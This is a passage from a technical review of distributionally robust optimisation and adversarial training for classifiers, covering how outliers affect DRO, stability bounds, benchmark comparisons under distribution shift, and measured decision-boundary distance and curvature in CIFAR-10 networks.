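The last column of the table shows where the protection fails. The hinge loss keeps rising with distance, so a positive at $-20$ has a loss of 21 if the boundary stays at 0 with $w=1$. At small radii, the learner gets a lower training objective by reversing the classifier. It then predicts positive only to the left of $-10.5$ and gets all nine ordinary positives wrong. ERM with the hinge loss does the same.

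With a larger radius, a less extreme stray point causes this failure. Under ERM, the boundary stays at 0 until the stray point passes $-19$. At a radius of 0.5, it stays there only until the point passes $-9$, because the penalty already cancels much of the benefit of a positive weight.

Wasserstein DRO with the 0-1 loss doesn't have this problem. At a radius of 0.04, it keeps the boundary at 0 whether the stray point is at $-0.8$ or at $-20$, since the ramp loss never exceeds 1. Ho-Nguyen and Wright note that the ramp loss was originally used partly because it resists outliers.

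### One high loss under a reweighting adversary

With a Kullback-Leibler adversary, a single bad point usually gains influence. Suppose nine training points have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 3. At temperature 1, the adversary weights each point in proportion to $e^{\ell}$, so the last point's share is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+9e^{0.1}}\approx\frac{20.1}{30.0}\approx 67\%,$$

compared with 10% under ERM. At a temperature of 0.5, its share is 97%.

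The weights understate the effect on training, because the logistic loss is also steeper for a badly misclassified point. The last point accounts for 53% of the summed slope sizes under ERM and 95% under DRO. This is the steeper loss from Hu and colleagues' theorem, which they conclude does more harm than good in classification.

Training then lowers the loss on the heavily weighted point, which moves the boundary. In the example with ten negatives and nine positives, now with the stray positive at $-2$ and the logistic loss, ERM puts the threshold at $-0.24$ and DRO at temperature 1 puts it at $-0.52$. Without the stray point, the threshold tends to 0 under both methods, so the stray point shifts it more than twice as far under DRO. At the DRO solution, the stray point has 16% of the weight, compared with 5% under ERM.

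Group DRO can put all its weight on a small group, though it can't single out one point. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, each member of a group of 20 then has a weight of 5% instead of the 0.1% it has under ERM, so one wrong label in that group counts fifty times as much.

### Outliers in real datasets

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this sensitivity on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained a two-layer network on 5,049 examples with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, and measured accuracy overall and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods did worse than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

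They then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times, each with a new model. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM performed only slightly worse, but the DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

The label flips are stronger evidence than the deletions because random flips create known errors. Deleting the fifth of the data with the highest ERM loss removes difficult but correct examples along with errors, which makes the whole task easier. Zhai acknowledges in his dissertation that high-loss samples are not necessarily outliers. Both tests change many examples at once, however, and accuracy that jumps between epochs does not show that the boundary depends on one point.

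Their remedy, also called DORO, discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of each training batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the ten-point example, discarding 10% removes the point with loss 3 and leaves the others with equal weights. The paper reports these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared DRO | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
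| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair in photos of faces) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments-Wilds (toxic comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Some of these differences are within the margin of error. On CelebA, DORO lowered the average accuracy of chi-squared DRO from 83.9% to 82.2%, but the 95% interval for chi-squared DRO is 3.2 points either way. DORO had a clearer effect on stability, reducing the standard deviation of average test accuracy across epochs from 8.9 to 1.6 points for chi-squared DRO and from 11.5 to 4.0 for CVaR. The standard deviation for ERM was 0.7 points.

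Zhai and colleagues used group labels to tune all the methods, choosing the settings and the best epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They found no satisfactory way to choose a model without those labels.

DORO works only if errors have higher losses than genuine members of rare groups. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, and the paper sets $\epsilon=1\%$ in several tests, which discards more examples than that group contains. In one test, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\epsilon=0.5\%$ and fell as $\epsilon$ increased further.

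### Outliers under a Wasserstein adversary

For Wasserstein DRO, enlarging the radius to allow for bad data rarely works. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) explains that an outlier lies so far from normal data that the ball must be very large to contain the true distribution. If the stray point at $-20$ should have been at $+1$, the radius would have to be at least $21/20=1.05$, and at that radius the classifier in the example no longer has a boundary. The paper instead uses an unbalanced Wasserstein distance, which can reweight the training data, subject to a penalty, as well as transport it.

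*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that the worst-case distribution typically moves outliers even farther out, which increases their influence. Restricting the ambiguity set to well-behaved distributions prevents this.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, combine both ideas. Their distance ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data that would have to move farthest, and their ambiguity set excludes distributions that are too spread out. In one experiment, they drew normally distributed inputs and labelled them with a linear rule. They then multiplied a random subset of the inputs by $-100$ without changing the labels, and shifted every input slightly. The multiplication moves correctly labelled points far onto the wrong side of the boundary, much like the stray point at $-20$.

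Across 20 runs with 10 to 100 examples, the outlier-robust method had a lower hinge loss on the clean data than standard Wasserstein DRO. The gap was less striking than in the paper's regression experiments, where larger outliers can make the error of standard DRO grow without limit. In classification, a score of zero everywhere guarantees a hinge loss of 1, which limits how much outliers can raise the loss. The experiment did not measure the position of the boundary.

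Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, dispute that this method handles bad *training* data. They prove that as the radius shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR over the worst $1-\varepsilon$ share of examples. With the ten losses above and $\varepsilon=10\%$, plain CVaR would drop one of the nine good points and raise the bad point's weight from 10% to 11%. The objection seems right for a bad point near the others. A limit on spread can still protect against very distant points, and Nietert and colleagues place their bad points far away.

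Li and colleagues treat the two problems separately. An opponent may first replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples with anything, and the learner must then do well on the worst distribution near the *clean* one. They start from the norm-penalty form of the robust objective for linear scores. Their algorithm updates the weights using a weighted average of the inputs, so they compute that average with a method that limits the influence of outliers.

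They prove that if the inputs have bounded variance in every direction, the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of bad data. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs roughly $d/\epsilon$ examples for $d$ input variables. DORO has a similar guarantee for the exact minimiser of its objective, but Li and colleagues note that its practical algorithm has no error bound. Both guarantees concern only the loss, so classifiers with similar losses can satisfy them and still have quite different decision boundaries.

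### Stability bounds for norm penalties

Learning theorists study the effect of one example under the name algorithmic stability. A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most $\beta$. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses a version that removes the example instead of replacing it. The average gap between training and test loss is then also at most $\beta$, which is the main reason for studying stability.

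Uniform stability takes the worst case over every possible dataset. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes it as distribution-free for this reason. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) also defines weaker versions, one that averages over the training data and another that also averages over the replacement point and the test example. An algorithm could be stable under the fully averaged version and still change sharply in response to a rare outlier.

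A squared-norm penalty gives a simple bound. Consider

$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the loss is convex with slope at most $K$ and no input is longer than $B$. Replacing one example changes the gradient of this objective by at most $2KB/N$. The squared norm becomes steeper as $w$ grows, so moving a distance $r$ away from the minimum produces a gradient of at least $\lambda r$. The new minimum is therefore at most

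$$\frac{2KB}{\lambda N}$$

away from the old one.

Wasserstein DRO leads to the penalty $\rho\lVert w\rVert$, whose slope is the same at every length of $w$, so the last step of the argument fails. Suppose 1,000 examples all have the input $x=1$, with 600 labelled positive and 400 negative. With the hinge loss and a score $wx$, the robust objective for $w$ between 0 and 1 is $1+(\rho-0.2)w$. Relabelling one negative example as positive changes it to $1+(\rho-0.202)w$. At a radius of $\rho=0.201$, relabelling that one example moves the solution from $w=0$, where the classifier has no boundary, to $w=1$.

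With a squared penalty and $\lambda=0.4$, the same change moves $w$ from 0.5 to 0.505, exactly as much as the bound allows. That movement would shrink in proportion to $1/N$ with more data. With the unsquared norm, any even number of examples split 60/40 has a radius at which changing one label switches $w$ between 0 and 1.

The boundary can also jump. In the stray-point example with a radius of 0.0099, moving the stray point from $-0.8$ to $-0.81$ moves the boundary from $-0.9$ to 0.

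This is consistent with the earlier result that for every radius some squared penalty gives the same solution, because the matching penalty depends on the data. When the solution $w$ isn't zero, the matching penalty is $\lambda=\rho/\lVert w\rVert$, so replacing an example at a fixed radius also changes $\lambda$. The stability bound compares two datasets at the same $\lambda$.

The optimal worst-case loss remains stable even when the classifier changes. In the 1,000-example case, relabelling one example lowers this loss only from 1 to 0.999, so an experimenter who tracked only that loss would see almost no effect.

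### Stability bounds for adversarial training

For adversarial training, the known bounds get worse as the attack gets stronger. The proof follows two runs of stochastic gradient descent on datasets that differ in one example. With a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, a step on a shared example never pushes the two parameter vectors apart. Only a step on the differing example can do so, and each run picks it with probability $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of parameter change, $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ give the bound

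$$\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n},$$

which *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) restates for variable step sizes.

The adversary breaks the part of the argument about shared examples. A tiny change in the parameters can change which altered input is worst, and the gradient then jumps. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, allow for a jump of up to $2L_z\varepsilon$ at every step, where $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget and $L_z$ is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. For convex losses, their bound is

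$$\left(2LL_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L^2}{n}\right)\alpha T.$$

More data shrinks only the second term. With $L=L_z=1$, $\alpha T=10$ and 50,000 examples, the ordinary bound is 0.0004, and a budget of 0.03 adds 0.6 to it.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far the parameters can drift, because an upper bound alone can't show that adversarial training is less stable than ERM. The lower bound grows with the budget and with $\sqrt T$. Such worst cases may not arise in simpler models. For example, with a linear score and Euclidean distance, the worst move is always parallel to $w$, so its direction changes gradually unless $w$ is close to zero.

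Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the analysis to networks of learners that train on their own data and share parameters with their neighbours. For convex losses, they derive a bound that also grows with the attack strength and the number of steps. Their logistic regression experiments are consistent with the bound.

The bounds match a pattern in image networks called robust overfitting. After some point in training, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Xiao and colleagues report it on four common image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and show theoretically that stopping training early improves stability. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) proposes a training algorithm that has a better stability bound and reduced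 robust overfitting in practice.

### One wrong label and the attack budget

Whether adversarial training fits a wrong label depends on how close the nearest examples of the other class are. In the stray-point example, the stray positive is 0.2 from the negatives. With the 0-1 loss and a budget below 0.1, a threshold at $-0.9$ classifies every example correctly even after the attack, so robust training still fits the stray point. With a budget of 0.15, the adversary can push all ten negatives and the stray point across that threshold, which gives that threshold an adversarial error of 55%. A threshold at 0 misclassifies the stray point but has an adversarial error of 5%, the lowest any classifier can achieve here.

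Robust training therefore stops fitting this wrong label only when the budget is more than half the distance to the negatives. A mislabelled image may be much farther than twice the budget from every image of its true class, and a flexible network can then fit the wrong label even under attack. Robust overfitting is consistent with this kind of memorisation, but a fall in test accuracy doesn't identify the training images responsible. To find them, an experimenter could flip the labels of a few known images, retrain with several random seeds, and check how often nearby test images change class under ERM and under adversarial training.

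## Benchmark experiments on accuracy under shifted populations

Real datasets usually have too many input variables to plot the decision boundary, so benchmark studies track it indirectly through errors on particular groups. DRO that weights named groups usually lowers the error on the worst group but raises the overall error. DRO that weights each example separately rarely improves on ERM by either measure. In the large comparisons on natural shifts between places or years, no robust method has consistently beaten ERM.

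### Linear models on eight datasets

After proving their theorems, Hu and colleagues compared linear models trained with ERM, f-divergence DRO and the variant of DRO in which all examples in a group share one weight. All three methods used cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to any number of classes, and a squared-norm penalty whose strength the researchers chose by cross-validation. Both DRO methods used the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a radius of 0.5.

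In the main experiment, each class was a group. For held-out data, the table gives the overall error rate and the highest error rate that an adversary could cause by changing the class shares within the same radius. Both are averaged over 50 random splits.

| Dataset | ERM | f-divergence DRO | DRO with weights tied by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4% / 62.3% | 26.7% / 53.5% | 33.4% / 36.7% |
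| adult | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
| fourclass | 24.0% / 36.9% | 25.7% / 38.0% | 27.2% / 29.5% |
| phishing | 6.1% / 7.6% | 6.4% / 8.2% | 6.0% / 6.5% |
| 20news | 28.9% / 44.1% | 30.6% / 45.0% | 34.7% / 40.0% |
| satimage | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |
| letter | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| mnist | 10.0% / 14.4% | 11.5% / 15.9% | 12.7% / 13.8% |

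The task in "adult" is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24% of the people in the dataset do, and a radius of 0.5 lets the adversary raise that share to about 71%. Combining these two shares with the reported error rates gives approximate error rates for each class. ERM misclassifies about 39% of high earners and 8% of everyone else, and f-divergence DRO has nearly the same error rates. With weights tied by class, the model misclassifies about 19% of each group. Group DRO made a similar trade-off between the classes in the 80/20 population.

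If the future population differs only in its class shares, the tied model makes fewer errors than ERM when high earners make up more than about 35% of it, and more errors below that share.

The class errors also don't show how the boundary moved. Changing only the intercept would shift errors from high earners to the rest, but so would a rotation that gave some inputs more influence. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could adjust the ERM model's intercept until its class errors matched those of the tied model, then count the people the two models still labelled differently.

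On five of the eight datasets (fourclass, phishing, 20news, satimage and mnist), f-divergence DRO did worse than ERM on both measures. The gap on fourclass is small compared with the variation between splits, but on satimage DRO raised both error rates by more than five points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the method was too sensitive to outliers, as their theorem about steeper losses implies. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take a test like the COMPAS deletions and label flips.

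Tying the weights did not always help either. On satimage, it raised the overall error by seven points and did not change the adversarial error, even though the method trains against this adversary. The surrogate loss probably explains this. When Hu and colleagues scored the models by surrogate loss instead of error rate, each method did best on its own objective, so a lower worst-case surrogate loss did not guarantee a lower worst-case error rate.

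In a second experiment, they merged the classes of four datasets into broader ones and used the original classes as groups. For example, they turned the ten digits of MNIST into a two-class problem with ten groups. f-divergence DRO was worse than ERM on both measures every time. The tied version always lowered the adversarial error, but sometimes greatly increased the overall error. On the letter dataset, the adversarial error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, while the overall error nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

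These tests favour the tied method because the test adversary uses the same groups, divergence and radius as the training adversary. Hu and colleagues describe the method's success as expected. A practitioner who guessed the wrong groups could not count on the same result.

### Group DRO in image and text networks

Sagawa and colleagues made the comparison with networks large enough to fit every training example. They used three tasks in which a shortcut gives the right label for most training examples. In the bird dataset described earlier, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In CelebA, the blond-hair task, few of the blond people are men. In the third task, MultiNLI, the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" often indicate contradiction. Each group is one combination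 of label and shortcut feature, so the rare groups contain the examples for which the shortcut fails.

With ordinary regularisation, both ERM and group DRO fitted nearly all the training data but did poorly on new examples from the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then used a much stronger norm penalty or stopped training early, so that the networks no longer fitted all the training data and the group weights could still affect training. With these changes, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points across the three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

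A gain in worst-group accuracy does not show that the networks had stopped relying on the background or the negation words, because it can have other causes. A network that became more likely to predict "waterbird" would correctly classify more waterbirds on land but fewer landbirds over water. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, that group's accuracy would rise even though the network used the background as much as before. A more direct test would be to swap the backgrounds of test images and count how many predictions change.

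### Balanced data and the equivalent mixture

Rebalancing the data, a much simpler method, soon rivalled group DRO. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) cite David Lopez-Paz's finding that simple rebalancing can improve performance on the worst group as much as regularised group DRO. Idrissi, Lopez-Paz and co-authors published the full comparison. They balanced the data by either discarding examples from the larger groups or giving more weight to the smaller ones, then trained with ERM.

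They also concluded that group labels matter most for choosing among trained models and much less during training. This makes it harder to attribute a gain to the objective. Suppose ten ERM runs have similar average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. Someone who uses group labels to pick the run with the highest worst-group accuracy gains about 4.6 points over a typical run without changing the objective. A fair comparison has to give ERM the same number of runs and the same group-labelled validation data as DRO.

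Słowik and Bottou offer a theoretical reason why balancing can work so well. Let $C_k(w)$ be the expected loss on group $k$ for a model with parameters $w$. They prove that at any local minimum $w^*$ of the group DRO objective, there are non-negative weights $\lambda_k$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \nabla C_k(w^*) = 0.$$

If there were no such weights, some small change in the parameters would lower the loss on every group at once, and $w^*$ would not be a minimum. So the group DRO solution is a stationary point of ERM on a mixture of the groups with shares $\lambda_k$. If the loss is convex, it is also a global minimum on that mixture.

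For a neural network, the stationary point can be a maximum rather than a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter and two groups, whose losses are essentially $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$. The worst-case loss is lowest at $w=0$, where both losses equal 0.76. But ERM on an equal mixture of the groups would move away from that point, since the average loss is only about 0.12 at $w=2$. They suspect that this rarely happens in very large networks, although they say the evidence is incomplete.

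Balancing gives the two classes equal shares of the mixture, whereas group DRO searches for the right shares. In the 80/20 population, the right mixture is half A and half B, so the two methods agree. They can differ if one class is harder to classify. Suppose class B has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and the learner minimises the 0-1 loss with a single threshold. Balancing then puts the threshold at 0.24, with error rates of 10.8% on A and 35.2% on B. Group DRO puts it at $-1/3$, where both error rates are 25.2%. ERM would choose that threshold too if B made up two thirds of the training data.

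In Słowik and Bottou's illustration, a linear support vector machine trained with ERM correctly classified 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority group. Training with DRO instead gave 83% and 82%. Because the majority lost 14 points and the minority gained 24, average accuracy would fall unless the minority made up more than about 37% of the population.

A group may also have a high loss that no decision boundary can remove. Suppose the lowest attainable error rate is 30% on blurred photographs and 5% on sharp ones. Group DRO may then let the error on sharp photographs rise towards 30% for a tiny improvement on blurred ones. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model on each group to find the lowest loss attainable for that group. The robust objective then compares how far each group's loss exceeds that minimum. If even the separate models are unacceptable, they advise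 collecting more data or changing the model before trying DRO.

With a convex loss, the solution for any mixture of the groups also solves DRO for some set of baselines, so in choosing the baselines the practitioner effectively chooses which mixture counts as fair.

### Natural shifts between places and years

Two widely used benchmarks from 2021 showed little benefit from robust training outside such constructed groups. WILDS contains datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as images from a new hospital. Models lost accuracy on the new populations, and existing robust methods, including group DRO, did not close the gap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods that train on several image domains and are tested on an unseen one. They found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best specialised methods. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*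 (2023) similarly reported that no method tested, including those for distributional robustness, consistently beat the baselines.

Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, object that DomainBed and TableShift mainly test covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In their own example, that relation also changes. To predict which new customers would not buy again within a year, an online retailer trained a model on customers who had joined before its first "buy one, get two free" promotion and applied it to those who joined afterwards. Before the promotion, large emailed discounts were a sign that a customer would leave, but afterwards they were a sign that the customer would stay. The probability that a neural network ranked a random leaver above a random stayer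 fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

Under a pure covariate shift, the Bayes classifier stays the same wherever the old and new inputs overlap. But if the relation between inputs and labels changes, the best boundary moves, and the training data may contain no information about the direction.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how common each kind of shift is. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations, mostly pairs of US states in census data, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In at least 80% of the pairs, accuracy fell mainly because the relation between inputs and labels changed. They also compared 22 methods in seven settings, using more than 86,000 model configurations. The methods ranked differently from one setting to the next. DRO methods were sensitive to their configuration, and methods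 designed for fairness or class imbalance performed about as well as XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

They also checked some older benchmarks for demographic groups, including Adult and COMPAS. They trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and measured its error on the smallest, such as non-white women. This error was close to the lowest that the same kind of model could reach on the smallest group. On these datasets, the boundary that suits the majority is therefore already close to the best one for the minority, so DRO can do little to reduce the minority's error.

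A new decision boundary can't always make up for a missing variable. In one case, an XGBoost model trained on Californian census data to predict income was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for how well each person spoke English, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Without that variable, two people with the same recorded inputs can have quite different chances of a high income in the two places, so no single boundary on those inputs can be right for both.

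The expanded version of this study (Wang et al., *Management Science*, 2026) concentrates on DRO and reports that robust methods did no better overall than ordinary ones. Model type and tuning procedure affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. This is probably the strongest evidence so far about DRO on tabular data, and it gives little reason to expect a gain from changing the objective alone.

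Individual papers still report large gains. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) again uses the "adult" dataset, to test a new version of group DRO that also allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group. The training data had equal numbers of people at each education level, and the test data had the original mix. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, near zero for standard DRO and 61% for the new method.

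The baselines in that experiment were unusually weak. ERM averaged only 55% accuracy, and standard DRO had a gap of close to 100 points between the best and worst groups at every setting tested. A classifier that gave nearly everyone the same label would produce this pattern if the groups separated high earners from the rest. In that case, the comparison would mostly show that the new method avoided a collapse like the ones at large Wasserstein radii. Hu and colleagues' ERM model was about 85% accurate on the same dataset without the artificial shift, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers built the training sample and groups.

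### Choosing the radius

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse how the radius trades protection against cost. Earlier theory mostly bounded the loss on the original population or on the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. They instead bound the excess loss on one particular target population, meaning the loss above the lowest attainable there. For Wasserstein DRO with a radius $r$, the part of their bound that depends on the radius is

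$$L\,\max(0,\,D-r) + \Lambda_r.$$

Here $D$ is the Wasserstein distance from the source population to the target, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which the loss of any model in the family can change as the data move. The first term accounts for the part of the shift that the ball does not cover. The second, $\Lambda_r$, is the most an adversary with radius $r$ can raise the loss of the best source model. For a linear score with the hinge loss and fixed labels, $\Lambda_r$ is at most $r$ times the dual norm of that model's weights.

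Suppose $D=0.3$, $L=10$ and the best source model has weights of norm 2.

| Radius | Uncovered shift | Cost of robustness (at most) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The guarantee is best when the radius equals the size of the shift, and at radii above 1.5 it is worse than ERM's. These totals are upper bounds on the excess loss, not predictions of it, and omit terms that don't depend on the radius. A smaller upper bound doesn't mean a lower error rate, because the theorem concerns a continuous loss.

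Even with a radius of exactly the right size, DRO can do worse than ERM if the population shifts in a harmless direction. Li and colleagues show this with inventory problems instead of classifiers. In one simulation, a shop orders two products, and running out of the second costs more. Under DRO, the shop orders more of the second product. This helps when demand for that product rises, but when demand rises mainly for the first, DRO does increasingly worse than ERM as the assumed size of the shift grows.

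The 80/20 population has the same asymmetry. The group DRO threshold makes fewer errors than the ERM threshold if class B grows to half the population. If class B shrinks to 10%, the ERM threshold has an error rate of 7.9%, and the group DRO threshold still has 15.9%.

For DRO with tied weights, Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to estimate the overall error and its spread across groups. The practitioner can then raise the radius until a further drop in the spread no longer justifies the extra error. This method requires only source data with group labels, but it won't help unless the future shift is a change in the proportions of those groups.

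Accuracy on the source population can be a poor predictor of accuracy on a shifted one. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a linear fit on source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy across models when they changed only the age mix within California. The fit explained 19% for the shift from California to Puerto Rico, and only 4% for traffic accidents in California and Oregon. In cases like the last two, the radius that looks best on source data may be a nearly arbitrary choice for the target. Liu and colleagues found that a small validation sample from the target population helped considerably. It would also let the practitioner check whether any positive radius outperforms a radius of zero.

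## Measured boundaries of image networks and the limits of small demonstrations

Researchers can also measure a trained network's boundary by starting at an image and changing its pixels until the predicted class changes. These measurements support the simple account that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data and flattens it. They also show that the boundary can be close to an image in dozens of independent directions at once, which a two-dimensional drawing cannot represent.

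### Fifty directions from one image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, made the most detailed measurements so far. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. They compared pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained on ordinary images and the other trained adversarially with a budget of 0.5 in Euclidean distance, where colour values run from 0 to 1. The main pair used ResNet-50, and a second pair used a larger architecture. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly.

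For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest change that altered the predicted class. It then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until it had 50 directions. The researchers also picked 100 random directions in the space spanned by these changes and located the boundary along each one, to see whether it stayed close to the image between the directions already found.

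These distances are upper bounds, since the optimiser may miss a closer boundary point. A lower bound requires a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that if the vector of class scores changes by at most $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance, and the top score exceeds the next by $m$, then no change to the input shorter than $m/(\sqrt2 L)$ can alter the prediction. With $m=1$ and $L=1$, the boundary is at least 0.71 away. For an ordinary network $L$ is unknown, and the estimates that are quick to compute are so large that the guaranteed distance is tiny.

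### Distance from the boundary

Paiton and colleagues report boundary distances as each network's accuracy at several sizes of image change. Dividing each of these accuracies by the network's accuracy on unchanged images gives the percentage of correctly classified images for which the boundary was farther away than that size.

| Length of change | First direction, ordinary training | First direction, adversarial training | Tenth direction, ordinary training | Tenth direction, adversarial training |
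|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

The median distance to the nearest boundary point, interpolated between the rows, is about 0.11 after ordinary training and 0.84 after adversarial training. The paper's tables and discussion show that distances rise, although its abstract can be read as meaning that they fall. A change of length 0.11, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, alters each by about half of one of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image.

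After adversarial training, the boundary still lay within the training budget of 0.5 for 28 of the 100 images, although the training was meant to push it beyond that distance. Overall accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 95.25% to 90.83%.

The larger architecture gave similar results, and switching from ordinary to adversarial training affected distance much more than changing the architecture did. Adversarial training also increased the distances on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The sample was only a hundred images, but the choice of images is very unlikely to explain a shift this large.

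### Curvature of the boundary and of the loss

A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, some of which may be large while the rest are close to zero. Paiton and colleagues computed them at the boundary points they had found in ten directions from each of 50 images. They used networks with smooth activation functions because a network with the common ReLU activation is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

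The boundary was flatter after adversarial training, both near the images and at boundary points between two test images. The flattening was stronger near the images than between them, and weaker in randomly chosen directions than in those that led quickly to the boundary. It agrees with the theory that links adversarial training to a penalty on the boundary's perimeter, though curvature is only indirect evidence about perimeter.

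Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, measure something closer to perimeter. They sample random points near the data and use a quick attack to estimate what share lies within a short distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share is proportional to the boundary's area. In convolutional networks, which suit images, smaller boundaries went with higher accuracy, while in fully connected networks the relation varied between datasets. The experiments varied the amount of dropout and not the adversary, so nobody has yet used this method to test the perimeter theory.

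Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) had reported this flattening earlier, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They took networks trained on ordinary images and trained them on adversarial examples for 10 or 20 more passes through the data. Drawings of the boundary before and after showed that it became flatter and moved farther from the images. Their numerical measurements, however, were of the curvature of the loss as the input changes, not the curvature of the boundary. The loss curvature, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply.

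The curvature of the loss can change while the decision boundary stays the same. With a linear score $w\cdot x$, the boundary is flat, but the logistic loss has curvature $\lVert w\rVert^2/4$ at the boundary in the direction of $w$. Halving $w$ divides this curvature by four without changing any predicted class. A drop in the curvature of the loss could therefore reflect lower confidence alone, which is why Paiton and colleagues' direct measurements matter.

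Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that weak and strong attacks gave similar results on the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.0% under a one-step attack and 56.9% under a twenty-step attack, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network. An imperfect search is therefore more likely to overestimate the distance to the decision boundary in an ordinary network than in an adversarially trained one. If Paiton and colleagues' optimiser had this bias, the true difference between their networks would be larger than the measured one.

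### What a two-dimensional drawing leaves out

In a drawing, a boundary close to a point is usually close on only one side. But in the ordinary ResNet-50, the typical distance to the boundary along the tenth direction was about 0.17, only about 1.6 times the distance along the first.

A single flat boundary could not produce this. If it lies at distance $D$ and $m$ directions at right angles to one another reach it at distances $r_1,\dots,r_m$, then

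$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(\frac{D}{r_k}\right)^2 \le 1,$$

so ten such directions cannot all reach it within $\sqrt{10}\,D$, or about $3.2D$. The boundary must either bend around the image or consist of several pieces, which is plausible because each image has nine other classes to border on. The random directions between the 50 also tended to meet the boundary only a little farther away. These averages leave out directions that reached the limits of valid pixel values first, which in some cases was more than half of them, so they probably understate the typical distance.

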